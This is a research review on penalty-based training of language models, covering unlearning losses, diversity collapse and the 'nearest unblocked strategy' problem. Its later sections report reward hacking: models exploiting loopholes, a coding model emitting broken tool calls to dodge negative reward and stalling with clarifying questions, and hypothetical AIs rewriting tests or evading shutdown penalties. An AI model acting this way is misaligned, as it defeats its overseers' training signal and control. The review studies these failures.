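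Since the gradient does not shrink either, each step keeps changing parameters that the model needs for everything else, until it loses its general abilities and often produces gibberish. Researchers call this catastrophic collapse. It differs from the squeezing in the five-reply example, where the reply that ends up most likely is sensible. When the most likely token gains probability at each position separately, the resulting text may not make sense.

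*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a replacement for gradient ascent, known as NPO, by taking the DPO loss and deleting the preferred reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. If $\rho$ is the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, its gradient is the gradient of $\log \pi(y)$ multiplied by

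$$w = \frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}$$

At the start of training, $\rho$ and the weight are both 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. When the text has become a tenth as likely as it was, the weight is 0.18 if β is 1 and 0.89 if β is 0.1. In this loss, a larger β makes the penalty fade faster. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

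In the five-reply example, five NPO steps against E with a β of 1 leave A with a probability of 0.67 and E with 0.002. Five steps of gradient ascent gave A 0.93, but gradient ascent had reached almost the same distribution as NPO after two steps, with A at 0.66 and E at 0.002. NPO therefore slows the squeezing but still shifts probability to the same replies.

With a β of 1, the weight is roughly proportional to the text's probability once the text is rare, and that probability is also how often on-policy training would sample it. In this respect NPO imitates an on-policy penalty while using a fixed dataset. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO still does not specify what the model should answer instead.

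Penalizing a model for producing a text might also teach it information in that text. Suppose a trainer penalizes a model for giving a password that appears nowhere else in its training data. If the model had one logit per reply, the penalty could only make the password less likely. In a neural network, an update that lowers the password's probability in one context could also store information about it that affects other contexts. Leaving a secret out of the training data therefore protects it more reliably than giving it the lowest possible reward.

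### Does negative training have a consistent destination?

Squeezing describes a single update. A long run could keep changing direction, or it could move steadily toward a particular set of replies that nobody specified. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method they call endpoint probing. After training, they collect the final model's replies to prompts it did not train on, and treat these replies as the endpoint. They then go back to earlier checkpoints and compute

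$$\delta = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the loss for imitating the endpoint replies and $\mathcal{L}$ is all or part of the training loss. A positive score means that a small step on $\mathcal{L}$ would make the final replies more likely. Because gradients add up, the researchers can score the positive and negative parts of a method separately.

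Wang and colleagues applied it to NPO with two Llama 3.2 models, of 1 and 3 billion parameters, on a benchmark for forgetting facts about fictitious people. The score was positive at every checkpoint over 70 steps. They conclude that purely negative training moved the models steadily toward an implicit target.

This result follows partly from the method. If only negative updates change a model, their overall effect must be to move it to wherever it ends up. The method does not guarantee that the score will never turn negative, however, and the fact that it never did suggests a fairly direct route. The test does not identify why the model ended up with those replies, so it cannot show whether they were the ones the original model favored, as squeezing predicts.

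In other methods the negative part behaved differently:

| Method | Positive part | Negative part |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | none | toward the final replies throughout |
| DPO, prompts like those in training | toward the final replies | no clear direction |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | toward them early, away later | away early, toward them later |
| PPO and GRPO | toward the final replies | away from them |

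PPO and GRPO sample fresh replies during training, and their negative updates mostly offset the positive ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that penalties keep the model exploring alternatives. Another possible explanation is that many penalized samples resemble the model's final replies, which is also why nearly correct answers caused trouble in the experiments by Deng and colleagues.

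The full PPO update scored slightly below zero, meaning it pointed away from replies the model ended up giving. The score must therefore miss some of what moved the model, perhaps because it describes plain gradient steps at a few checkpoints rather than the updates the optimizer made.

Comparing NPO with the on-policy methods is still useful, but it does not isolate the effect of sampling, because the PPO and GRPO runs also rewarded good replies and involved different tasks. A run that applied only penalties to fresh samples would be a closer comparison, and researchers have tried such training mainly on math problems.

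## Does penalizing errors reduce or preserve diversity?

On mathematics problems, a model trained only on penalties gave answers about as varied as before training, while one trained only on rewards gave less varied answers. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that penalties collapse behavior. The result holds for some models and for fairly short runs. Most other measurements of diversity loss come from training that mixed penalties with other signals.

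### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem. One run used only the wrong solutions, each with a reward of −1, and another used only the right ones, each with +1. Neither run had a KL penalty. For comparison, the researchers ran PPO and GRPO on both kinds of solution with a KL penalty (β = 0.001). Every run also had a very small entropy bonus.

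The table shows the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
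| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on penalties alone and training on rewards alone both made the model much more accurate on MATH. After penalty-only training, it still solved 96.9% of the problems within 256 attempts, the same as before training. After reward-only training, it solved 91.2%, and it was already behind the original model at four attempts. The AIME results show the same pattern, but the 2025 competition had only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

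A model can have a high pass@256 even after losing much of its variety. In the five-reply example, exact-gradient training that lowers A to 0.01 leaves the refusal at a probability of 0.011, compared with 0.06 under exact conditioning, yet the refusal would still appear at least once in 256 samples 94% of the time. The entropy curves are therefore better evidence. With penalties alone, entropy on the test problems stayed close to the untrained model's throughout training. With rewards alone it dropped quickly, and with PPO and GRPO it fell more gradually, to levels in between.

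The exact gradients of the two objectives are equal, so the difference comes from how real training departs from those gradients. Zhu and colleagues point out that penalties stop once the model solves a problem every time. Rewards of +1 without a baseline continue, and the model keeps drifting randomly toward a few solutions. They also argue that penalties protect basic language skills, because penalizing a token with a probability of 0.99 barely changes its logit. But rewarding such a token barely changes its logit either, so this cannot explain why the two runs differed.

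The rewards-only run also learned from more samples per batch, because right solutions outnumbered wrong ones once the model solved most problems. Some of its extra narrowing may therefore come from more training. But it ended up slightly less accurate on MATH than the penalties-only run, so the lost coverage did not bring higher accuracy there.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in the mode where it answers without a long stretch of reasoning first. Before this training, the model solved 94.5% of MATH problems at the first attempt in its reasoning mode. Training with penalties alone raised the non-reasoning mode to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Training with rewards alone did not improve it and reduced its pass@k on MATH and AMC23. These results support the researchers' view that penalties redirect a model toward abilities it already has, and suggest that the improvement depends on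 the model having those abilities. The researchers tested only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size.

Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps when training used only penalties. Weighted-REINFORCE, which adds a small reward for right answers, did not decline, and it had the best or nearly the best results in most columns of the table.

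Unsolvable problems may contribute to the decline. If the model never solves a problem, every sample earns −1, so the exact gradient is zero and the updates are only noise. Such problems make up a growing share of the wrong answers as training continues. But Weighted-REINFORCE gets the same noise from them, so noise can be the cause only if the small reward for right answers counteracts it.

### Other models and open-ended questions

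Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and again found that penalties kept entropy high while rewards lowered it. Penalties also made solutions longer, and rewards made them shorter. They also counted short word sequences that had not appeared in any earlier solution. Penalties-only training produced the largest share of these, and rewards-only training the smallest.

The effect on ability depended on the model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, penalties alone matched the pass@32 of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that learns from both correct and incorrect answers. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to imitate a stronger reasoning model, either penalties alone or rewards alone made performance worse as training continued. With Qwen3-8B-Base, penalties alone produced no steady progress, and the model eventually generated garbled text.

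High entropy does not prevent garbled text, which is a different failure from collapse onto a few replies. Tang and colleagues attribute garbled text to penalties that keep moving probability from likely tokens to others until irrelevant tokens gain probability. *ResRL* (2026) raises a related concern, that penalties also suppress what wrong solutions share with right ones. It therefore penalizes only the part of a wrong solution's internal representation that right solutions do not share.

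Tang and colleagues then trained on both kinds of answer and made the penalties on selected tokens five times as strong. This raised entropy when the selected tokens were the 20% to which the model had assigned the highest probability, and lowered it when they were the 20% with the lowest. As the squeezing effect would suggest, penalties can raise or lower a policy's entropy depending on how likely the penalized text was. This helps reconcile the results on fresh samples with the damage that fixed datasets of unlikely text can do.

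In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on medical questions with free-form answers. They trained Qwen3-8B with a graded reward that combined format, word overlap with a reference answer, similarity in meaning to that answer, and another model's judgment. Because answers weren't strictly right or wrong, they treated an answer as negative if its reward was below its group's average.

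Training on negative answers alone again kept entropy higher and made answers longer. On one of the two test sets, these answers overlapped more with the reference answers than those from training on positive answers alone (0.194 versus 0.147), but the judge model scored them much lower (0.544 versus 0.783). Overlap measures only how close an answer is to the reference, so it does not support Zeng and colleagues' reading of it as a sign of diversity. The remaining evidence for variety is the higher entropy, which could come from new wordings rather than new ideas.

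This training also differs from a prohibition because the reward ranks acceptable answers instead of treating them as equal. An acceptable answer can still receive a penalty if the others in its group were better.

All three groups got good results with fixed weightings that counted penalties more than rewards, by a factor of ten for Zhu and colleagues, two for Tang and colleagues, and five for Zeng and colleagues. A small amount of positive reward seems to prevent the instability of training on penalties alone without removing most of the benefit for diversity.

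### Collapse in runs that use both signals

Ordinary training on verifiable rewards often narrows a model. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on about 40,000 math problems. First-attempt accuracy kept rising, but after about 300 steps, average pass@256 on four test sets was lower than before training. On Minerva, one of the four, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first-attempt accuracy rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while its pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

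Part of the loss came from a change of method. Qwen2.5-Math models solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and it gradually displaced code. Code had been more accurate on Minerva, so the change hurt performance there.

A purely negative reward could have the same effect if one method led to violations more often, just as a ban on swearing makes a harmless opening rarer if swearing often follows it. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that penalties on fresh samples mostly raise the probability of replies that are already likely, whether or not they are correct. Their GRPO runs used rewards and penalties together, so the results don't show how much of the narrowing came from this effect of penalties.

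A smaller experiment isolates the effect of rewarding success. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 points. The reward was 1 for a valid path and 0 for an invalid one, with no baseline and no KL penalty. The model reached 100% accuracy on its training tasks, but the variety of its paths kept falling until it gave only one for each pair of points. Its accuracy on new pairs then fell.

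The paper proves that once the model has stopped making invalid moves, each further update, on average, either moves it further from an even spread over the valid moves or leaves the distance unchanged. If the rewards had been −1 for invalid paths and 0 for valid ones, a perfectly accurate model would have received no more updates, so the loss of variety after that point comes from the positive rewards. A KL penalty preserved variety in this experiment but limited training accuracy.

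Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe a more severe failure in which accuracy itself collapses. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five common methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. With each method, accuracy on problems from the 2026 AIME improved for a while and then dropped abruptly.

Their explanation depends on "strategies", which are groups of solutions to a problem whose probabilities tend to rise and fall together when training updates the model. The researchers identify these groups by comparing the gradients of the solutions' log-probabilities. On MATH problems, the groups largely matched solution methods that a person would recognize as different.

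Huang and colleagues prove two results under simplifying assumptions. First, as long as accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 100%, training very likely concentrates nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. Second, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate on a varied set of problems. Training eventually leaves it with fewer, and accuracy collapses. The second result requires different problems to have different answers, so it does not apply to GPQA, a science test with four options per question. The researchers use this to explain why concentrating on one strategy need not cause a collapse there.

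They also prove that, if each strategy's reward is fixed, a KL penalty cannot prevent concentration when one strategy earns sufficiently more than the others. Suppose two strategies start out equally common and succeed 90% and 80% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If training can only change how often the model uses each strategy, a β of 0.01 makes the better one $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. If training can also remove the failures within each strategy, at the same β the optimal shares are 53% and 47%. A prohibition therefore concentrates strategies less if the model can learn to avoid violations without abandoning the strategy that led to them.

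To prevent the collapse, Huang and colleagues give the model hints toward four different ways to solve each training problem and add a term that holds back the fastest-growing strategy. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 43.3% for the best of the other training methods. The hints alone brought little or no improvement, which supports the idea that preserving several strategies matters.

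The study cannot show whether rewards or penalties cause the concentration, because every method it tested uses both. Late collapses can have other causes. Tang and colleagues link one collapse in their runs to a mismatch between the software that generates samples and the software that updates the model.

Other papers attribute the loss of diversity to the training objective. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that GRPO implicitly targets a distribution concentrated on the single solution with the highest reward. This argument does not imply collapse when training only penalizes a behavior, because all permitted replies tie for the highest reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) starts instead from the fact that the objective does not depend on how probability is divided among correct answers, and adds pressure to divide it equally.

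### Diversity loss across post-training

After learning to predict text, most chat models go through several more stages of training, together called post-training. The usual order is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, then preference training such as DPO, then reinforcement learning.

In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of outputs compared with supervised fine-tuning, according to *Narrative Flattening* (2026). This method uses a model of human preferences to assign graded rewards, so any loss of variety could come from favoring high-scoring replies, from discouraging low-scoring ones, or from the preferences themselves.

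*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much diversity Olmo 3, a family of open models, lost at each stage. The Think version learned from reasoning written by two other models, and the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero versions went straight to reinforcement learning, without imitation or preference training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 answers and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

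| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Most of the diversity loss happened before the model received any reward or penalty for its own samples. In the Think version, imitating two similar teachers alone removed more than half of the diversity. Reinforcement learning, which used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, changed diversity little on average. But on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it lowered the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

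The 93% for RL-Zero is less impressive than it looks because these models had not changed much in other ways either. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think version.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested Mistral-7B before and after supervised fine-tuning, and again after DPO. It sorted ten answers to each of 200 questions into groups with similar wording. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and to 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages reduced it by about the same amount. The paper attributes the loss of diversity mainly to DPO because the share of questions with all ten answers in one group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% during DPO. A single DPO update makes one reply more likely, makes another less likely and passes on a judge's preferences, so the experiment cannot separate the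 effects of these three.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the narrow favorites exist before post-training begins. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama-3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, 30 of which showed how to write a metaphor. None of these dealt with the five topics used in the test, but the model still had a clear favorite comparison for four of the five.

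The researchers then added one example per topic. When the example used the model's existing favorite metaphor, that metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of samples. When it used an implausible one, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not learn it, and 48% of its metaphors for time still used a river. The model needed five to seven copies of the same implausible example to learn it. The training contained no penalties, rewards or preference pairs, so none of these created the favorites. A prohibition applied later would start from a reference model that already has them.

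*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests. It found that individual models repeat themselves and that models from different developers often give very similar answers.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) questions how the original study measured this. Answers to the same prompt can get high automated similarity scores even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above the original study's main threshold of 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but the rest included many different comparisons.

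They also note that the original study had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) supplies some. Across 23 models and 13 languages, the average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between human answers to the same prompts. If each human answer came from a different person, the fairest comparison is with answers from different models, which narrows the gap from 0.200 to 0.093. Studies of finished models cannot identify what causes the similarity, because each model has been through pretraining and several kinds of post-training.

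Human preference for the typical is another possible cause. The researchers behind verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks a model for several replies with a probability for each, proposed in 2025 that human raters favor text that feels familiar. The formula for the exact optimum shows how such a taste would narrow a model. If the reward includes a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the target for equally good replies becomes

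$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

When α equals β, this squares the reference probabilities before rescaling them. In the five-reply example with A removed, B's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.83, and the refusal's falls from 0.06 to less than 0.01. A flat penalty has no such bonus. But if human raters decide what counts as a violation, they may wrongly flag unusual replies more often than familiar ones, which would introduce the same preference for familiar replies.

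### From mathematics to style and conduct

A math checker penalizes wrong answers until the model mostly gives right ones, but a penalty on flattery has no further effect once the flattery stops, so what replaces it depends more on the starting model. Penalties worked for Qwen2.5-Math-7B partly because many of its likely alternatives to a wrong answer were right. When the penalty is on a style, the model's likely alternatives may not be good.

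Mistakes in mathematics are also varied, so penalties fall on many different tokens in many contexts. A bad habit, by contrast, may consist of a few phrases that recur at the same point in every reply. If a model opens most replies with praise, the penalties repeatedly fall on the same opening words, where only a few alternatives are likely. The exact-gradient calculation predicts the strongest concentration at such points.

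Karouzos and colleagues provide some evidence about tasks that allow many correct answers. They separated the diversity that models lost by dropping wrong answers from the diversity they lost among right ones. The loss among right answers made up less than 10% of the total on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 57% to 64% on math problems, and 83% on IFEval. IFEval is the closest of these tests to a prohibition, because it checks whether replies obey instructions that almost any content can satisfy, such as a length limit or a ban on certain words.

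Supervised fine-tuning and DPO are more likely than checking such rules to have caused the loss of diversity on IFEval. The RL-Zero model trained only on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while the models trained on code kept 88%, although weak learning could again explain part of the difference.

The usual measures of success could also miss a loss of variety in style. On a story-writing task, the final Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a judge model preferred their stories in more than 97% of comparisons. A judge that reads one story at a time cannot detect that a model's stories are much alike, and pass@k does not apply to stories.

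A direct test would penalize one habit of style or conduct on fresh samples, with no other reward, and compare the model's new behavior with that of the reference model conditioned on avoiding that habit. None of the experiments described here made that comparison. The results from mathematics show that penalties need not collapse a policy, but they do not predict which replies will replace a penalized style.

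## The nearest permitted substitute

Before today's language models existed, writers on AI safety expected a system that was forbidden one behavior to switch to the most similar permitted one. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, sets out the reasoning. The argument assumes that the system is pursuing some other goal, which a purely negative reward does not provide, so it fits some kinds of training much better than others.

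### The argument

Arbital gives the example of an AI whose only goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers more options and plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of −100 for administering heroin, so the AI plans to use cocaine. They then penalize every prohibited drug, and the AI looks for a new drug that isn't prohibited.

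After its programmers penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, the AI plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin to volunteers. After one more penalty, it goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit, it thinks of altering human brains so that they produce their own opiates.

The reasoning behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

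1. The forbidden act scored well on an underlying goal, which is why the system chose it.
2. Similar acts score nearly as well on that goal.
3. The penalty covers only the acts that its author foresaw.
4. The system's next choice will therefore probably resemble the forbidden act.

The premises do not always hold. Arbital notes that in tic-tac-toe, anyone can check the whole board and confirm that no other square works like the center, so banning the center leaves no close substitute. Chess is too complicated for such a check, but a chess program with a correct definition of winning does not need a list of forbidden moves. The argument is strongest when there are too many close substitutes to list and nobody can define the intended goal exactly.

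Coding tasks often provide close substitutes. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models found they could copy a finished solution from the project's version history, a leftover build folder or a parallel source folder instead of writing one. A penalty for reading the version history would not have covered the two folders. But the shortcuts turned up in different sets of tasks, so this is evidence that close substitutes exist, not that a model will switch from one to another.

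Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls problems like this patch-resistant, meaning that most simple fixes would only make them reappear somewhere else. They may still be solvable, but adding one penalty after another is unlikely to solve them.

One cause of patch resistance is that the unwanted act helps with almost any goal. If programmers penalize an AI for disabling its shutdown function, it can let the shutdown happen and have another program restart it. If they also penalize running after a shutdown, it can build a separate system to carry on its work. Another cause is that people cannot describe what they want in simple terms. An AI with the goal of making people smile more might hold their lips in place with metal pins. If programmers change the goal to producing pleasure, giving people heroin would again satisfy it.

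Paul, a commenter on the first article, accepts most of the argument but doubts that it describes a separate problem. He considers any design that maximizes an explicit goal minus some ad hoc penalties "totally doomed", so he expects sensible researchers to build something else. The author suspects that other designs will also end up maximizing something over a large set of options.

Some developers train language models on a score minus a list of penalties, which is close to the design that Paul dismissed. A KL penalty or a limited number of steps can make the problem milder by keeping the model well short of the maximum.

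### Two meanings of "nearest"

In the happiness example, the nearest substitute is the next-best way to reach the goal. For a policy tied to a reference model, the nearest substitute can also mean the permitted reply the model was already most likely to give, which can be a different reply.

Suppose the prompt in the five-reply example asks the model to make a program pass its tests. The table shows the share of tests that pass after each reply, followed by two target distributions. In both, the penalty on A is large enough to remove it. In the last column, the trainer also gives a reward equal to the share of tests passed, and β is 0.1.

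| Reply | Reference probability | Tests passed | Penalty only | Penalty and reward for tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rewrites the tests so that they always pass (forbidden) | 0.50 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B: repairs half of the program | 0.30 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| C: repairs a smaller part | 0.12 | 30% | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| D: stores the expected answers in the program | 0.05 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| E: refuses | 0.03 | 0% | 0.06 | under 0.001 |

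D cheats in a slightly different way from A and is the next-best reply for passing tests. With only the penalty, B remains the most likely reply. When the trainer also rewards passing tests, D's probability rises to 93%. D overtakes B when β falls below 0.45/ln 6, or about 0.25. A flat penalty with no other goal therefore favors the permitted reply that was already most probable, even if another is more similar to A.

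A purely negative reward can still lead to D if earlier training has shaped the reference model. Suppose the developer first trains only on test scores, also with a β of 0.1. The optimum gives A a probability of 0.94 and D a probability of 0.06. The developer then uses this model as the new reference and penalizes only A. The new optimum gives D a probability of 0.93, the same as if both rewards had applied at once, because the factors $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ from the two stages multiply. A developer who adds a penalty to a model already trained with reinforcement learning should therefore consider what the earlier rewards favored.

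The penalty does not favor D for resembling A. In a real network, the resemblance can even be a disadvantage. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, penalizing some refusals made others less likely. A penalty on its own may therefore suppress the closest substitute along with the forbidden reply.

### Eurisko and the changing rules of a wargame

One historical case is Eurisko, a program that won a naval wargame two years in a row even though the organizers changed the rules in between. In *Nature of Heuristics III*, Douglas Lenat describes entering it in the 1981 and 1982 tournaments of Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a fixed budget on a fleet of futuristic ships. Eurisko started with a fleet of 20 large ships, varied the designs, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the results into new design rules.

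Most entrants in 1981 fielded about 20 ships, each with one huge weapon. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. It also included a tiny ship so agile that ordinary enemies could not hit it. If a battle went badly, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would in effect start again.

The organizers then removed most of these advantages, for example by banning repairs. Eurisko's 1982 fleet consisted mainly of very fast ships with no armor, and it won again.

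Housman's (1982) draft of the rule changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, supports parts of this account. Housman lists ships that are "impossible to hit" among the game's problems. He proposes that the highest dice roll should always hit a small fighter, and that tournaments should drop the repair rules.

The 1982 fleet won in a new way, replacing the slow, armored ships of the earlier fleet with fast, unarmored ones. The similarities between the fleets were more abstract, such as the absence of large weapons and a general rule that nearly extreme designs work best.

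One smaller substitution was closer to the behavior it replaced. In 1981, a damaged ship could immediately trade places with a ship in the rear. After the organizers slowed this exchange, Eurisko found a design in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility.

Eurisko is good evidence that a program searching for ways to reach a goal can get around new restrictions, and that the next-best option may look quite different from the forbidden one. It is weak evidence about penalties in language models because it had an explicit goal, compared designs in simulated battles, and had a person's help. Lenat reviewed its work about every 12 hours of computing, deleted rules he considered bad, and credits himself with about 60% of the win.

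### What replaced penalized behavior in language models

Recent experiments usually penalize a behavior while another reward still favors it, so they test "nearest" in the sense of next-best. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules for *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They based 32 on real rules with documented loopholes and left out the amendments that had closed those loopholes.

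The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write strategies that score well under the remaining rules. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the training program added a patch to the prompt to close it, and strategies that violated the patch then earned zero.

The model kept finding other loopholes. In the 32 historical cases, its strategies matched 61% of the real amendments on average, compared with 43% when the same model received the growing list of patches but no training.

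In a simulation of American drug-patent law, the first patch stopped companies from stacking several 30-month delays on a competitor. Later patches dealt with settlements that paid competitors to wait, and then with reformulated drugs that extended a company's exclusive rights. All three methods keep cheaper copies off the market.

Liu and colleagues extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100. Most reached their best score early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Later strategies often combined an old mechanism with the wording of the patch against it, so penalizing the visible signs of a fault can leave the fault in place.

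Multiplying the negative terms in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but barely changed the share of amendments matched. This is consistent with the third premise, because a larger penalty on listed acts still does not apply to unlisted ones. A KL penalty also made little difference on three of the historical cases. Making sampling less random had the largest effect, but it only lowered the share of amendments matched from 70% to 57%.

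The experiment probably exaggerates how readily an ordinary model would look for loopholes. It gave strategies a bonus for beating the best score so far, which rewards novelty more strongly than most training does.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) penalized stylistic habits as they emerged. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write a counselor's next reply to a patient, using scores from a reward model that imitates psychologists' preferences.

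Every five steps, GLM 5.2, another language model, looked through a sample of replies for bad habits that the scores seemed to encourage. It could add one habit at a time to a list of penalties. A third model checked every reply against the list, and the trainer subtracted 0.5 from the reply's score for each habit that model found.

GLM 5.2 listed 20 habits over 200 steps, and five of them are variants of explaining the science behind a symptom or an exercise when the patient has not asked. The first, from step 25, is padding the assignment of a simple activity with explanation. The others, from steps 57, 102, 162 and 177, include giving a mini-lecture on why a symptom matters and a long account of how a technique works.

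This looks like a habit moving to its nearest unpenalized form, but the design of the list may also have contributed. GLM 5.2 was instructed to write narrow descriptions, and a penalty expired after any step in which no reply triggered it. An old habit could therefore return and get a new description.

The opening word "Okay" is a simpler case. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with it rose from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, it rose the same way until the list explicitly covered such openings. The paper prints four replies from the end of the penalized run, all of which open with an acknowledgment other than "Okay", such as "Got it" or "That makes a lot of sense". Four replies are too few to establish a pattern, and an acknowledgment may be a reasonable way for a counselor to begin.

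The penalties helped even though some habits came back in new forms. On new conversations, the model trained without penalties showed more than four of the listed habits per reply on average, while the penalized model showed fewer than two. Late in training, the penalized model scored 3.84 on MindEval, a benchmark that rates counseling conversations from 1 to 6, compared with 3.39 for the model trained without penalties.

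Baldo and colleagues also trained a model to write stories. In a run without penalties, almost all its stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model alone was enough to cause this unintended preference.

A substitute can also be a way to avoid being scored. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. The team originally discarded replies with invalid tool calls, which are malformed commands to read a file or run a program. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for failing.

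Training doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of a discarded reply, but that probability can still rise when penalties make failed attempts less likely. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples instead of discarding them. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, a substitute close to refusing, and this required another change to the reward.

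### Learning the purpose behind a series of patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested that a system could learn what a series of patches has in common. In his example, a cleaning robot hurries through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, and next time it breaks a blue one. After more patches for other colors, the robot could infer that it should not break any vases.

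The robot has to generalize somewhat even from the first patch, because it must recognize white vases in any room and any light. Armstrong hoped that, with enough varied patches, a learner could work out unwritten prohibitions. He also asked whether it might learn to manipulate people instead.

One objection is that the vase example is unusually easy, because the intended rule is simpler than the list of colors. In other cases, the simplest rule that fits the patches is the wrong one. If programmers penalize only the damage they notice, "do not let them notice damage" fits every patch just as well as "do no damage".

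Arbital objects more broadly that human values have too many independent aspects for a set of labeled examples to cover, so gaps will reappear whenever the system gains new options.

The counseling experiment produced a long series of narrow patches, partly because its instructions asked for narrow penalties to avoid punishing good replies. This is evidence against another objection, that such a series would never arise because a competent person would ban breaking things in general.

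Baldo and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing Armstrong's idea. They made about 15,000 pairs of replies, each matching a high-scoring reply free of the listed habits with one that showed at least one of them. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original model's roughly 30,000 examples. When they used it without penalties, the counseling model's MindEval scores again rose and then fell while its reward kept rising.

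With the new reward model, GLM 5.2 listed 15 habits. Judging by the full descriptions, at least six closely match habits on the first list, so the lists seem to overlap more than Baldo and colleagues suggest when they describe the new habits as mostly different. One habit, asking several questions at once, has the same title on both lists. Some of the overlap may come from GLM 5.2 itself, because its instructions named this habit as a typical fault.

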